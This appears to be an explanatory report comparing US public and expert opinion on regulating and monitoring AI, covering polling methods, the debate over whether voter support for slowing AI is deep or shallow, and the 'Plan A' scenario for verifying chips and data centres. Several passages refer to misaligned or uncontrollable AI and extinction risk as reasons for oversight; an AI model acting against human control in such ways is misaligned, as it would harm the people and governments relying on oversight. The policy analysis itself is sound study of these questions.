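# What voters and technical experts think about overseeing and monitoring AI, and what that makes politically possible

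## Who is being compared, and what kinds of oversight are at issue

Oversight of artificial intelligence is any arrangement in which someone outside an AI developer checks or limits what the developer does. It includes restriction, which means rules that forbid, delay or set conditions on building or releasing AI, and monitoring, which means collecting information to enforce rules. Governments have argued about both for several years, and pollsters, especially in the United States, have asked people what they think.

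In an October 2026 poll, 80% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans supported stricter government regulation of AI, according to Reuters' *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously*. Congress had still not agreed on a law when the poll came out. AI experts are more optimistic about the technology than the public is. The Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) reports that in 2024, 56% of the experts surveyed expected AI to affect the United States for the better over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of American adults.

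Some writers infer from the polls that oversight based on monitoring chips, data centres and developers would pass more easily than technical people expect. Others answer that public support is shallow, or that such monitoring would be dangerous. Much depends on who counts as "technical people" and what would be monitored.

### The public, voters and technical experts

The public means adults in general, as national surveys sample them. Voters are a narrower group, made up of registered voters or, in some polls, people the pollster judges likely to vote. Reuters and Ipsos polled 4,506 adults in October, of whom 3,526 were registered voters, and the party figures above describe only the registered voters. Politicians have good reason to care more about voters, but a figure for voters in one poll and a figure for all adults in another describe different groups.

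Technical experts are people who research or build AI. No register of them exists, so each research team has to define the group itself. McClain and colleagues listed authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences, kept those who lived in the United States and confirmed that their work related to AI, and received 1,013 responses. Some of the conferences dealt with business, policy or ethics, so the sample could include an ethicist who had given a talk but not an engineer at a leading AI company who had never published or presented.

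Two larger surveys defined experts more narrowly, as people who write AI papers, and their results look hard to reconcile. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) surveyed 2,778 people in October 2023 who had published in six leading AI journals and conferences. Between 38% and 51% of them, depending on the question's wording, thought it at least 10% likely that advanced AI would lead to human extinction or something equally bad. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4,260 responses, collected in the summer of 2024, from people with AI papers on arXiv, a website where researchers post their work. About three-quarters of the responses came from people in universities or research organisations. Only 3% of respondents named existential risk, the danger that AI destroys humanity or its prospects, as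 their biggest worry.

These findings can both be true. A researcher may put the chance of catastrophe at 10% and still worry more about fraud, which is already happening. The two teams also distrust each other's methods. O'Donovan and colleagues object that asking for probabilities treats researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future, and they point out that an organisation focused on existential risk runs the conference-author survey. That organisation replied in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that its invitation never mentioned risk, and that 15% of the people it contacted took part, compared with only 4% for the arXiv survey. O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6% because they count everyone who opened the survey, which was 7,595 of the 99,516 people invited. The 4,260 usable answers come to just over 4%.

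In the conference-author survey, respondents who had given little or no thought to smarter-than-human machines gave a median 5% chance of extinction or something similar, the same as everyone else. This comparison is the best check on whether worried people were overrepresented in the survey, and it is fairly good evidence that they were not. It does not make the 5% a reliable forecast, and AI Impacts does not present it as one.

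Safety researchers, who study how AI might cause serious harm and how to prevent it, are a much smaller group. Only 10.3% of respondents to the AI Impacts survey called the social effects of smarter-than-human machines a particular interest of theirs, which gives a rough upper limit on safety researchers' share of the sample. Many safety researchers entered the field because they already thought the danger was serious, so a poll of them is a poor guide to the views of AI researchers at large.

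Experts' views also vary by employer. In the Pew study, 60% of experts at universities had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private companies. But company staff do not always side with their employers' commercial interests. In July 2026, employees of competing AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development should that become necessary. The signers included Anthropic's chief executive and OpenAI's chief scientist, and more than 1,300 employees had signed by September (Fortune, 2026). The list of signatures does not show what share of the workforce signed or what the others think.

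Some studies include an even wider range of people. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* combines AI scientists, industry leaders and policy researchers in one panel. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026) compares the public with "practitioners", mainly on language technologies. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* has a more useful design because it separates academic economists, AI company employees, AI policy researchers, people with a record of accurate forecasting, and the general public.

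### A ladder of monitoring

Monitoring can aim at very different targets. They form a rough ladder, on which each step up touches more people.

1. Chips and data centres. A company that rents out computing power checks the identity of a customer who wants thousands of advanced AI chips, and records how much computing that customer uses. A duty to establish who one's customers are is a know-your-customer rule; banks already live under one. Chip tracking, which means keeping a record of where advanced chips are and who holds them, also belongs here.
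2. Developers and their training runs. A developer has to notify a government agency when it trains a model using more than a set amount of computing.
3. Users and their conversations. A chatbot company scans what people type for requests such as help with making a dangerous virus, and reports the accounts to the police.
4. The whole population. Phone and internet companies have to keep records of everybody's communications for a year, including those of people who have never used a chatbot.

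People call all four "surveillance", and much of the disagreement comes from mixing them up. Someone who proposes a register of chips and someone who fears a government reading private messages can argue at length without disagreeing about any actual measure. People do disagree about whether a state that had taken the first step would stop there, but settling that requires separate evidence about how governments behave.

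Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) describe the lower two steps in detail in *Governing Through the Cloud*. They want companies that rent out computing power to keep records, verify what customers are doing and, in some cases, cut off those who break the rules. They argue that such a company could probably use billing and basic hardware data to tell whether a customer is training a large model or running one, and how much computing power the job has used. It could not tell what data went into the training, or whether the developer had run a particular safety test, without access to the customer's code and data. The proposals target only the few customers whose jobs cost tens of millions of dollars or more.

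The precedents Heim and colleagues cite cover many more people than the proposal would. Banks check the identity of ordinary account holders, airlines keep records on passengers, some governments make communications companies retain data on their customers' activities, and laws against child sexual abuse material require computing companies to detect and report it. Heim and colleagues use these examples to show, correctly, that governments often enlist private firms as intermediaries, but a sceptical reader could also see them as examples of monitoring that affects nearly everyone.

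### How to read a poll

The more reliable surveys start from a random sample. Pew recruits its panel by writing to households picked at random from a postal list that covers an estimated 90% to 98% of the population, then inviting the adult in each household with the next birthday (Pew Research Center, *Methodology*, 2025). Statisticians call this a probability panel because nearly every adult has a known chance of selection. An opt-in sample consists of people who volunteered, often by joining a website that pays for answers. It is cheaper and faster, but nobody knows how likely any given person was to be included.

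Not everyone selected at random replies. In August 2024, 91% of the panel members Pew asked answered, but the response rate falls to 3% once people who had refused to join the panel or had dropped out are included. Pew then weights the answers, counting some people more and others less so that the sample matches the population on gender, race, education, party and other traits. Weighting corrects for having too few young men, for example, but not for a trait nobody measured, such as a dislike of answering strangers' questions, which may matter when the subject is monitoring.

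The margin of error covers only the luck of the draw. For a simple random sample of *n* people, of whom a share *p* give a certain answer, the usual 95% margin is

$$1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

In a poll of 1,000 people who split evenly, the margin of error is 3.1 percentage points, so a result of 55% means roughly 52% to 58%. If 250 of the 1,000 are Republicans, their margin is 6.2 points, because a sample a quarter of the size has twice the margin. If 55% of those Republicans favour a measure, the true figure could easily be 49% or 61%. Comparisons between subgroups are even less certain. The margin on the difference between 250 Republicans and 250 Democrats is nearly 9 points, so a reported gap of 7 may be due to chance.

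Weighting widens these margins. The formula gives 1.3 points for Pew's 5,410 respondents, but Pew reports 1.6, about what a simple random sample of 3,750 would give. The formula has no firm basis for an opt-in sample, even if the pollster reports a margin of error.

Who paid for a survey also matters. The *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) presents a voter survey by the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), a group that campaigns for stronger AI policy. Anthropic, which builds AI, has also surveyed Americans and found that they want accountability from AI companies. Neither sponsor's interest is a reason to discard the results, but sponsors choose the questions, their order and which findings to headline. A finding is therefore more credible when sponsors with opposed interests reach it separately, or when it goes against the sponsor's own interest.

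The wording of a poll question can change the result by more than the margin of error. Many people tend to agree with whatever statement a pollster reads out, particularly on a subject they have thought little about. *What the public thinks about AI and the implications for governance* (Dreksler, Clare and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 poll in which 82% of US voters agreed that technology executives cannot be trusted to regulate their own industry, a figure this habit probably inflated. It also cites a 2022 international survey in which 71% disagreed that "AI regulation is not needed". That result is more convincing because the habit of agreeing worked against it. A question with balanced answers avoids the problem. When the Associated Press and the research centre NORC asked whether AI was developing too fast, too slow or at about the right speed, 64% chose "too fast" (Los Angeles Times,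 *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026).

The comparison also has to account for people who are unsure. In the Pew study, about six in ten adults worried more that the government would do too little to regulate AI than that it would do too much. In a national survey reported in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), only 41% said that federal regulation would not go far enough, 27% said it would go too far, and about a third were unsure. "Too little" was a more common answer than "too much" in both surveys, but it was a majority only in Pew's.

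Respondents can answer most of these questions without giving anything up. In a trade-off question, they must choose between two things they may both want. Ipsos and Google, for example, asked people in many countries whether AI policy should put advancing science and medicine first or protecting industries through regulation. Such questions come closer to real politics, but the pollster decides what people must give up, and a badly chosen pair forces a choice that no legislature would face.

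In a conjoint experiment, each respondent repeatedly chooses between two proposals shown side by side. For each proposal, a computer randomly sets what the government would monitor, who would run the scheme and how much it would add to the price of AI services. In an invented example, 1,000 people judge five pairs each, which gives researchers 10,000 proposals to analyse. Proposals to monitor chips win 56% of their contests, and proposals to monitor users' conversations win 44%. Because the other features vary at random, the 12-point difference is the effect of what is monitored, and researchers can measure it without asking respondents to explain their choices. A win rate doesn't measure the level of support, because respondents have to pick a proposal even if they detest both.

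### What makes a policy feasible

A policy is feasible if it could be adopted, enforced and kept, given public opinion, institutions and organised interests. These are three separate requirements, and there is a recent American example of difficulty in meeting each.

Congress's failure to agree on a law is a problem of adoption. The voluntary safety principles that President Trump announced with six leading AI developers in the autumn of 2026 are weak on enforcement. The companies agreed to work with independent auditors, but Reuters notes that the agreement sets no consequences for a company that does not comply. Executive Order 14110 shows the difficulty of keeping a measure in place. The order, which President Biden signed in 2023, was meant to make computing companies identify their foreign customers and report when those customers trained highly capable models. Heim and colleagues built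 their scheme on it, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

Polls are mostly evidence about the first hurdle, passing a rule. A majority can press a legislature to pass one, but it cannot detect a hidden training run, and it may have lost interest by the time a new president wants to remove the rule. How hard a majority presses depends on salience, which is how much an issue matters to people when they think about politics or vote. In October 2026, two-thirds of Americans wanted more regulation of AI and only 12% wanted less, yet AI still ranked behind inflation and the economy as a priority for the president and Congress, according to Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A senator who votes against more regulation may therefore lose very few votes among the people who want it.

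## Two views of public opinion: ready for restrictions, or broad but shallow

Most people who follow the polls agree that a majority of Americans want stricter rules for AI, but they disagree about how settled that opinion is. Some believe the public has already decided that AI should slow down, and that companies, lawmakers and many experts have failed to notice. Others believe people are uneasy about AI but have not decided what should be done, so laws passed in their name could miss the dangers that worry safety researchers most.

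### The case that the public is ready

People who fear that AI could kill everyone began to put faith in the public only fairly recently. For years, most of this "AI safety community" of researchers, writers and funders thought it hopeless to ask governments or voters to hold the technology back. Katja Grace argued against that attitude in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (December 2022), published three weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. She complained that her colleagues would happily try to design a superhuman machine of perfect goodness, yet thought it delusional to try to coordinate large numbers of people to stop building a dangerous one.

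She collected the reasons she had heard. The blogger Scott Alexander had worried that a campaign for delay would mostly slow down the United States and the more careful companies, and leave the race to everyone else. Some people thought it practically impossible to convince AI professors of the danger, let alone a large part of humanity. Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher, expected regulation to fail because politicians, voters and businesses all like technology that creates jobs and cures diseases. He also feared that trying to regulate would turn AI researchers against the people warning them.

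Byrnes was partly guessing about voters, and Grace guessed differently. She had talked about AI risk with many strangers, including Uber drivers and a makeup artist who gave her a long speech on the dangers of advanced AI, and she could not remember having trouble persuading them. She suspected that the hardest people to persuade belonged to intellectual circles close to the safety community. She did not treat these conversations as a survey, and she took the polls of the time to show substantial but not overwhelming concern. She also pointed out that societies already hold back many valuable technologies, such as human cloning, so slowing AI would not be unprecedented.

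Better evidence came in July 2023, when YouGov surveyed 1,001 voters online for the AI Policy Institute, which Daniel Colson had just founded. *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI as New Institute Launches* reported that 72% preferred to slow down the development of AI and 8% to speed it up. About three-quarters thought AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race, including 78% of Republicans and 75% of Democrats. Voters favoured a federal agency to regulate AI by more than three to one, and Republicans by two to one. A second batch of results, published in August as *Poll Shows Voters Want Rules on Deep Fakes, International Standards*, showed that 60% wanted international rules for military AI like those for nuclear weapons.

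The AI Policy Institute openly aimed to "pressure lawmakers to take action". It reasoned that politicians have an incentive to support a slowdown if a strong majority of voters wants one. But it conceded that AI was still less salient than other issues because its effects had so far been moderate, so its strategy depended partly on people coming to care more. It still held this view in June 2026, when it described a "safety majority" among likely voters of both parties.

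Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and author of the newsletter *Import AI*, wrote that the 2023 poll appeared to show "a divergence between elite opinion and popular opinion", with ordinary people much more cautious about the technology. Vox quoted him in an article that contrasted the poll with statements by OpenAI's Sam Altman and Microsoft's Brad Smith, who had both argued that Americans should not slow down while authoritarian rivals pressed on. The article's writer hoped the figures would embolden policymakers, and recalled that five months earlier the idea of slowing AI had been practically taboo in the technology industry.

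Clark's observation has lasted, but YouGov had polled only voters. For the comparison with elites, he relied on what he knew of the people around him.

Other polls in 2023, several of which AI Impacts compiled, found less support for slowing down. In a survey by the research firm Public First, 33% wanted to slow AI development, 39% wanted it to continue at about the same pace and 11% wanted to accelerate it. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* reports that in the Sentience Institute's survey, 49% thought development was too fast, 30% thought the pace was fine and only 2.5% thought it too slow. Many people therefore choose the current pace when a poll offers it as an answer. Support for faster development was more consistently low. It was 8% in the AI Policy Institute's poll, 15% when that poll worded the question differently, and no higher in any of these three surveys.

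The polls embarrassed some members of the safety community. *Our current big stupid: not preparing for 40% agreement*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, argued that people who wanted to stop dangerous AI had responded for a decade by researching AI, and had thought it gauche to ask governments for a ban. It said they had no plan when the public turned out to be somewhat receptive. The post asked readers to imagine that 40% of people came to fear losing control of AI as much as its author did, perhaps because another 1% of the population was losing its jobs every month. With that much support, it argued, the United States might treat the manufacture of AI chips as it treats uranium enrichment, so advocates should already be studying chip supply chains and the points where a government could block them.

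Readers disagreed about the history. One recalled that as late as early 2023, Eliezer Yudkowsky, probably the best-known writer on extinction from AI, thought anyone working on AI policy was hopelessly naive. He advised them to try first to ban gain-of-function research, which makes viruses and bacteria more dangerous in order to study them, and learn from that how hard policy is. Another reader defended the old reluctance, arguing that almost nobody expected general AI soon before ChatGPT, so the public would not have been receptive and politicians would not have listened. If that reader is right, public opinion changed and the community took about a year to notice, rather than misjudging the public for a decade. Grace's conversations with drivers, many of which took place before the pandemic, are weak evidence against this, but nobody ran the poll that would settle it.

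The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, had long worked on the technical problem, but it adopted a new objective of convincing major powers to shut down the development of the most advanced AI systems. Clark quoted the statement in his newsletter and was struck by how direct it was. The institute expected strong enough laws only if policymakers themselves came to understand that misaligned AI smarter than people would kill everyone, so it did not count on vague majority support.

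Other people have since concluded that the public is ready for restrictions, and most of them are not thinking about extinction. Aaron Regunberg, writing in The New Republic in November 2025, called an anti-AI position "electorally compelling" for Democrats and expected it to become essential. Josh Marshall, in Talking Points Memo's *The Grand AI Disconnect*, marvelled that the public's dislike of AI had taken so long to surface. He wrote that in the big news outlets, anyone who expressed more than a general caution about rogue AI had felt like a Luddite. Eileen Yam of the Pew Research Center made the point more mildly, telling the podcast host Robert Wiblin that the rich debate about AI goes on mostly among insiders, industry leaders and policymakers, while about half the country has no college degree.

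### The case that support is shallow

In December 2025, Politico reported that a range of Democratic lawmakers and strategists wanted their party to oppose AI openly and unreservedly. Eric Levitz responded in Vox a few days later with *What the public really thinks about AI* (2025), also published as *The political backlash to AI is overstated*. He agreed that voters were anxious and wanted regulation. In one Gallup poll, they preferred keeping rules for safety and data security to developing AI as fast as possible, by 80% to 9%. But Levitz thought pundits had mistaken unease for hatred of AI.

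His evidence was that the same public also likes a good deal about AI. A survey by Navigator, a left-leaning pollster, found 49% of voters favourable to AI and 41% unfavourable. Gallup found that 79% thought it important for the United States to have the most advanced AI in the world, and 56% wanted the government to spend more on AI research. People also weren't thinking much about the subject. When the Associated Press and NORC asked them to name five problems the government should tackle in 2026, only 3% mentioned anything to do with technology. In Navigator's survey, three-quarters of voters had heard little or nothing about new data centres in their communities.

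Levitz also pointed out that Marshall had misread a Pew poll. Marshall took the finding that 17% of adults expected AI to be good for the country as a sign that AI was extremely unpopular, but only 35% expected it to affect the country for the worse. Levitz concluded that about two-thirds of the public expected a positive or neutral effect. That slightly overstates the result, because the two-thirds includes everyone who did not answer "worse", and some of them may not have known what to expect.

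Levitz cited a poll by Blue Rose Research, a Democratic data firm, in which 40% were optimistic about AI and 36% pessimistic. Within about a month of his article, Blue Rose Research (2026) asked about AI's long-term impact on society and found 18% optimistic and 39% pessimistic. This was probably because different questions or answer choices swayed people without a firm view, not because optimism halved over the winter. The gap between the polls weakens Levitz's claim that the public leans towards optimism, but it supports his larger point that the public has not made up its mind. In that January survey, AI ranked only 29th of 39 issues in importance, although it had risen more than any other issue in a year.

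Levitz's case could stop holding, since he said himself that a financial crash caused by overbuilt data centres, or mass unemployment caused by AI, would swell the backlash. In *Seductive Salience*, Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, predicts what would follow: "High-salience AI politics is high-volatility AI policy." That prediction should trouble advocates more than a poll showing indifference, because many of them assume nearly the reverse, that once people care about AI, politicians will take an interest and then act on what the public thinks about AI policy.

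Leicht argues that in a few years it will be obvious to voters that AI matters, but not how. The benefits will mostly arrive as general economic growth or as medicines that took years to develop, so few people will credit AI with them. Layoffs at a factory or office are much easier to notice. The dangers he takes most seriously, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons and models that act unpredictably, may cause serious harm without clear warning. Many of AI's critics also believe the technology is a scam, and people who think AI doesn't work are unlikely to demand protection against it becoming too capable.

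Politicians then have to explain the issue, and they link it to what they already wanted to talk about. Senator Bernie Sanders has spent his career attacking corporate power and now campaigns for a pause in AI development. Senator Josh Hawley, a longtime opponent of the big technology firms, attacks AI companies. Others can link AI to child safety or to dislike of President Trump, who is close to parts of the industry. On Leicht's account, AI's unpopularity will then depend on whether people keep believing these explanations and on how they feel about prices, jobs and the direction of the country, so a rise in inflation could do more to advance AI regulation than a frightening result in a safety test.

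There are already signs of this. The Politico article, which Low (2025) reposted, quoted Lakshya Jain, a pollster who wanted Democrats to be bolder. His argument was about billionaires and the cost of living, and would have worked equally well against another rich industry. Data centres attract similar anger. Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026) reported a poll by the consulting firm Milltown Partners, which found that only a small fraction of the people who oppose data centres live near one. Milltown advises leading AI companies, which might welcome the idea that this opposition is about something else. But Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power*, which is critical of those companies' executives, also treats the buildings as a stand-in for AI itself. In *AI populism's warning shots* (2026), Jasmine Sun traces the anger to a hostility towards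 elites that was part of American politics before most people had heard of chatbots.

A freeze on new data centres illustrates what Leicht fears. It would please people who worry about electricity bills and might slow the industry somewhat, but it would not require any developer to report a training run or test a model for dangerous abilities. A company could still train its next model in the data centres it already has. A reporting duty needs a sensible threshold, a definition of what counts as a training run, and an agency that can understand the reports. Leicht thinks that for some measures, including safety rules for the most advanced models and international treaties, a roughly right version can be worse than none. He would rather have specialists and politicians settle these quietly before the public takes sides. For issues that will become popular causes anyway, such as job losses,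 he advises preparing workable policies that a populist politician could adopt.

Grace had answered part of this in 2022, when safety advocates worried that an alarmed public and ignorant regulators would produce the wrong rules. She replied that slowing something down takes much less understanding than making it run well. She argued that badly designed regulation often delays things, usually by accident, and that people impeded genetic engineering without knowing how it works. Leicht partly agrees, because he thinks popular anger is good at blocking things. His example is how musicians in Nashville and people who fear extinction from AI helped defeat proposals to stop American states from regulating it. But these allies wanted different things once the question became what the law should require instead.

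The two views differ more about what AI safety needs than about voters. If almost any delay helps, public anger is useful even when people are angry for the wrong reasons. But if safety depends on well-designed rules, that anger may lead to bad ones and use up the political will needed for better ones. Leicht acknowledges that people who think the chance of catastrophe is very high will take any progress they can get, however unreliable.

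Regulation advocates also object that companies will spend heavily to prevent rules unless the public frightens them. Leicht considers this a rational response to an industry that refuses all compromise, and he warns companies that a few more months without regulation could lead to much harsher rules later. But he rejects the comparison with the long fight against tobacco companies, because today's safety advocates have money and access to policymakers. His plan needs companies to expect a backlash, even though he asks advocates not to hurry it along. If companies expect people to stay as uninterested as Levitz found them, they have little reason to compromise.

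He also admits that he is proposing to delay the public's say on a question that affects everyone, and writes that this keeps him up at night. He argues that voters elect representatives to attempt solutions and can judge the results afterwards, and he would give those representatives until at least the next presidential election. His argument will not satisfy anyone who thinks the important decisions will come sooner, or who reads the 72% as an instruction the public has already given.

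### What would settle the disagreement

Surveys, experiments and the record of past legislation can test most of the claims that divide the two camps.

1. Do experts want less oversight than the public does? Clark contrasted cautious voters with a more hopeful elite, but a researcher who expects great things from AI may still want strict rules for it. The comparison needs surveys that put the same questions to both groups.
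2. Does support survive a price? If most people still want to slow AI down when the question mentions dearer services, fewer new medicines or a Chinese lead, the case that the public is ready gets much stronger. If the majority disappears, Levitz is right that people want incompatible things and have not yet had to choose.
3. Which danger do people have in mind? Someone can agree that "we could lose control of AI" and mean that employers and governments will use it against her. She may have no interest in a rule about models that escape human control. An experiment that varies the purpose of a rule while keeping its content the same would show how much of the support is transferable.
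4. Do voters punish politicians who ignore them on AI? The AI Policy Institute's strategy depends on it, and election results will be better evidence than asking people how they intend to vote.
5. What happens to the laws when public attention rises? Leicht predicts bills that follow the economic mood and miss the most serious risks. Grace would expect even clumsy bills to slow things down. Legislatures have handled enough alarming technologies to give both predictions a fair trial.

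## The argument that oversight by monitoring would be easy to sell

Most of the polls in that dispute ask about slowing AI down. A related argument holds that monitoring would be easier to sell to voters, because most of them would hardly notice it. It runs as follows:

1. Voters already live with government inspections of food and medicine, with banks that check their identity, and with electronic records of what they buy.
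2. Monitoring AI would fall on a few chip makers and data centres, so it would intrude on most people less than their bank does.
3. Mostly technical people fear that it would create a "surveillance state".
4. Voters worry about AI.
5. So monitoring AI should meet little popular resistance.

The conclusion is only about popular resistance, so it could be true even if chip makers lobbied hard against the rules or China refused to take part. The premises depend mostly on what people tolerate, fear and want, so surveys could refute them. Much of the material for the argument comes from a debate in the summer of 2026 over one very detailed proposal.

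### What Plan A would monitor

*AI 2040*, subtitled "Plan A", is a scenario published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters led by Daniel Kokotajlo. It describes year by year how the United States and China could agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. Without such a deal, the group expects superintelligence in 2030. The group calls Plan A a recommendation, not a prediction.

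The two governments don't trust each other, so each must be able to catch the other cheating. Scott Alexander wrote some of the scenario, though he is not listed as an author, and he explained how the deal would work in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) and a later essay. The steps are these:

1. Factories that make AI chips register with the government and accept inspections. There are only a few, run by companies such as TSMC in Taiwan, Intel in the United States and SMIC in China. American and Chinese auditors check that new chips go only to licensed buyers.
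2. The buyers, such as Google, also register and accept inspections. They need further permission to resell a chip.
3. The two governments trace the chips already in use. Most are in data centres that consume a power plant's worth of electricity, and sales records should lead to the rest. The project expects to find 98.5% of them.
4. The chips move to licensed data centres, which have to be very secure against cyberattack and admit the other country's inspectors.
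5. Any data centre that trains AI publishes basic information, such as the size of its training runs, in a public database. It must also be possible to prove that the centre is running the code it claims to run.
6. The chips eventually carry cryptographic software that lets either the United States or China halt their work at any time. Cruder off switches would do until that software is ready.
7. After 2030, neither country allows companies to train new open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Developers have to publish the research behind their models instead, so that any company with as much computing power could build something comparable.

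According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), inspectors could already visit data centres, count the chips and install security cameras to make sure none are removed. Checking a chip's location remotely would need new technology. Alexander expects the equipment for monitoring what data centres do to take another year or two. Friedman notes in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that, by the project's own assessment, some of the core work has not started.

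Nearly all of these measures belong on the two lowest steps of the ladder of monitoring, chips and developers. None requires anyone to read what people type into a chatbot. Plan A would reduce that kind of monitoring, because it calls for "zero data retention" in consumer AI, meaning companies would not keep users' conversations.

Concentrating on hardware makes good technical sense. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) explains that developers need huge amounts of computing power to train the most advanced models, and that the large clusters of machines are easier to monitor than data or algorithms. Premise 2 is therefore a fair description of how Plan A would begin.

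It describes the scenario's later years less well. In the 2030s, AI makes the economy grow so fast that governments worry about one country overpowering another, or about somebody turning a cancer cure into a biological weapon. They confine this growth to special economic zones that all the parties monitor heavily, so inspectors would be watching much more than chip factories and data centres. Other proposals based on chip tracking extend further from the start. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would also prohibit research that brings superintelligence closer, and enforcing that ban means checking what researchers do.

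### Alexander's defence

Several critics called Plan A an "Orwellian dystopia" or a "global panopticon". Alexander replied in *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*. He distinguishes the direct burden a rule puts on what it regulates from the indirect harm of enforcing it. A ban on cocaine directly affects people who want cocaine, but it also indirectly led to police raids without warning, street searches, and drug cartels. He thinks people who talk about a surveillance state must mean indirect harms like these, and he doesn't see why paperwork for chip factories would cause them.

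The direct cost would probably be a rise in chip prices of perhaps a few percent. Alexander admits this is a guess, but points out that the price of a given amount of computing power falls by about 30% every year anyway.

To gauge the indirect burden of regulating AI chips, Alexander compares them to controlled medicines such as Xanax and Adderall. American factories that make these drugs and pharmacies that buy them must register with the government and accept inspections, and the pharmacies must also prove that they are secure. Xanax still costs only about $14 for a month's supply. Doctors and patients put up with a lot of aggravation, including extra forms, missed prescriptions and occasional crippling shortages, but most other people live as they did before. Alexander expects chips to be easier to regulate than Xanax, because there are fewer factories and bigger companies own them.

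When a pharmacy sells a controlled drug, it records the sale in a database that every doctor in the state can consult. The database shows which patients take which medicines, and Plan A's chip rules involve nothing so personal. If Americans accept the database, they might well accept a register of the chips that Google owns.

But the comparison leaves out the foreign inspectors. No Chinese official can audit American pharmacies or shut them down remotely. Nuclear arms control is a closer precedent, since American and Russian inspectors visited each other's bases under the START treaties. *Introducing Plan A* mentions those treaties mainly to warn that agreements fall apart. The treaties lasted a few decades before tensions over Ukraine led to New START's suspension in 2023, and it expired in 2026.

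Alexander estimates that regulation would move the chip industry from about the 50th percentile of American industries to about the 95th in how annoying it is to work in. This estimate is rough, and none of the three guesses in a footnote matches both figures. Alexander's own guess was a move from the 40th to the 75th percentile, a chip expert he consulted guessed from the 20th to the 95th, and the AI model Claude Fable's guess was from the 60th to the 97th. In all three, the burden grows a lot, by 35 to 75 points, and falls on companies.

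#### Phones, laptops and open-weight models

Alexander says that a rule about chips would not apply to phones. If it did, it would be much harder to sell. An H100, one of Nvidia's advanced AI chips, costs about $40,000, so a laptop that costs less doesn't contain one. Linking many ordinary devices together works badly, because each has little memory and data travels between them slowly. The largest training run so far to use scattered machines reached only about 0.1% of the scale of a leading model, even though those machines had AI chips.

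Plan A estimates that training one frontier model, meaning one of the most capable models of the day, would take 5–10% of the world's phones and computers. Alexander can just about imagine the Chinese government trying this, but not in secret.

That protection depends on how many devices there are. Plan A suggests that if consumer hardware production were on track to roughly double, governments might have to cap it and let manufacturers trade permits, or require chips that cannot train AI. Alexander expects this point to come in the mid-2030s at current growth rates, and sooner if AI sets off an economic boom. Nobody would need a licence for a laptop, but buyers might pay a tax on it for a while. Shoppers would notice the tax, and premise 2 doesn't allow for it.

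He concedes that the end of new open-weight models would be a real loss of freedom, but doubts it would be a large one, because the newest ones cost over $100 million to train and companies may not give models away once they cost $10 billion. He also recalls that the US government banned Claude Fable for fear that people would use it for hacking and terrorism, then let Anthropic release it again only with more safeguards. Developers can't add safeguards to an open-weight model once it is on other people's computers, so he expects governments to restrict such models in any case.

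Alexander is less confident than Plan A that publishing research would make up for the loss. A less idealistic government could adopt the ban, which concentrates power, and drop the duty to publish, which spreads it. He claims only that the ban would not require surveillance. Large companies would stop training the models, and nobody would search people's computers for old ones.

#### The chip rules of January 2026

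Alexander then lists five chip controls and asks readers to guess how many Plan A supports. He answers that Plan A never had to consider them, because the Trump administration "quietly enacted all of them this January". He had not seen any of the people who warned that Plan A would destroy freedom comment on those rules.

The official text, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), took effect on 15 January and contains all five controls in some form.

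| Alexander's description | What the rule requires |
|---|---|
| Chip makers identify their customers as a bank would | The exporter confirms that the chips are not for military or other barred uses, and obtains a description of the recipient's know-your-customer procedures |
| Chip makers prove that their customers identify their own customers | The recipient screens anyone who uses the chips remotely, and the exporter lists intended remote users from China, Russia and six other places |
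| Customers do not pass on trained models without informing the US government | If the recipient or end user rents out computing power, the exporter verifies that it will not transfer models trained on the chips to undisclosed users or without the bureau's authorisation |
| Chip makers certify physical security at their customers' customers | The exporter describes physical security at the recipient |
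| An independent laboratory checks all the chips | An independent American laboratory checks every shipment, and may test a sample of the chips |

Alexander describes the rule's conditions fairly well, but he leaves out their scope. They apply to sales of certain chips to China and Macau, namely Nvidia's H200, its equivalents and weaker models. A chip maker that sells to Google for use in Virginia doesn't have to meet any of them. The rule also loosened American policy, because officials now consider each application for these exports separately instead of presuming that they will refuse it. The Bureau of Industry and Security said in its press release that allowing the sales under controlled conditions would strengthen American technology. Alexander himself mentions, near the end of the essay, that the conditions were part of what he considers a foolish plan to sell chips to China.

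So the silence he noticed is weak evidence about how people would react to Plan A. Someone who fears government control of computing had little reason to protest when the government permitted more sales. The bureau also issued the rule without inviting public comment, as the law on export controls allows, so there was no official docket for objections. The bureau expected about 100 more licence applications a year. The rule does show that an American agency can write and impose such conditions on chip exporters, and was willing to do so under a president who had revoked his predecessor's order on AI.

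#### The surveillance people already have

Alexander's last argument is that people who fear a surveillance state already live in one. His bank knows who sold him a $9.99 sandwich, and would alert the government if the seller were Iranian. AI companies already monitor conversations too. Months before a mass shooter killed eight people in Canada in February 2026, OpenAI banned the killer's ChatGPT account over posts about gun violence. About a dozen employees reportedly debated whether to tell the police, and the company's leaders decided against it.

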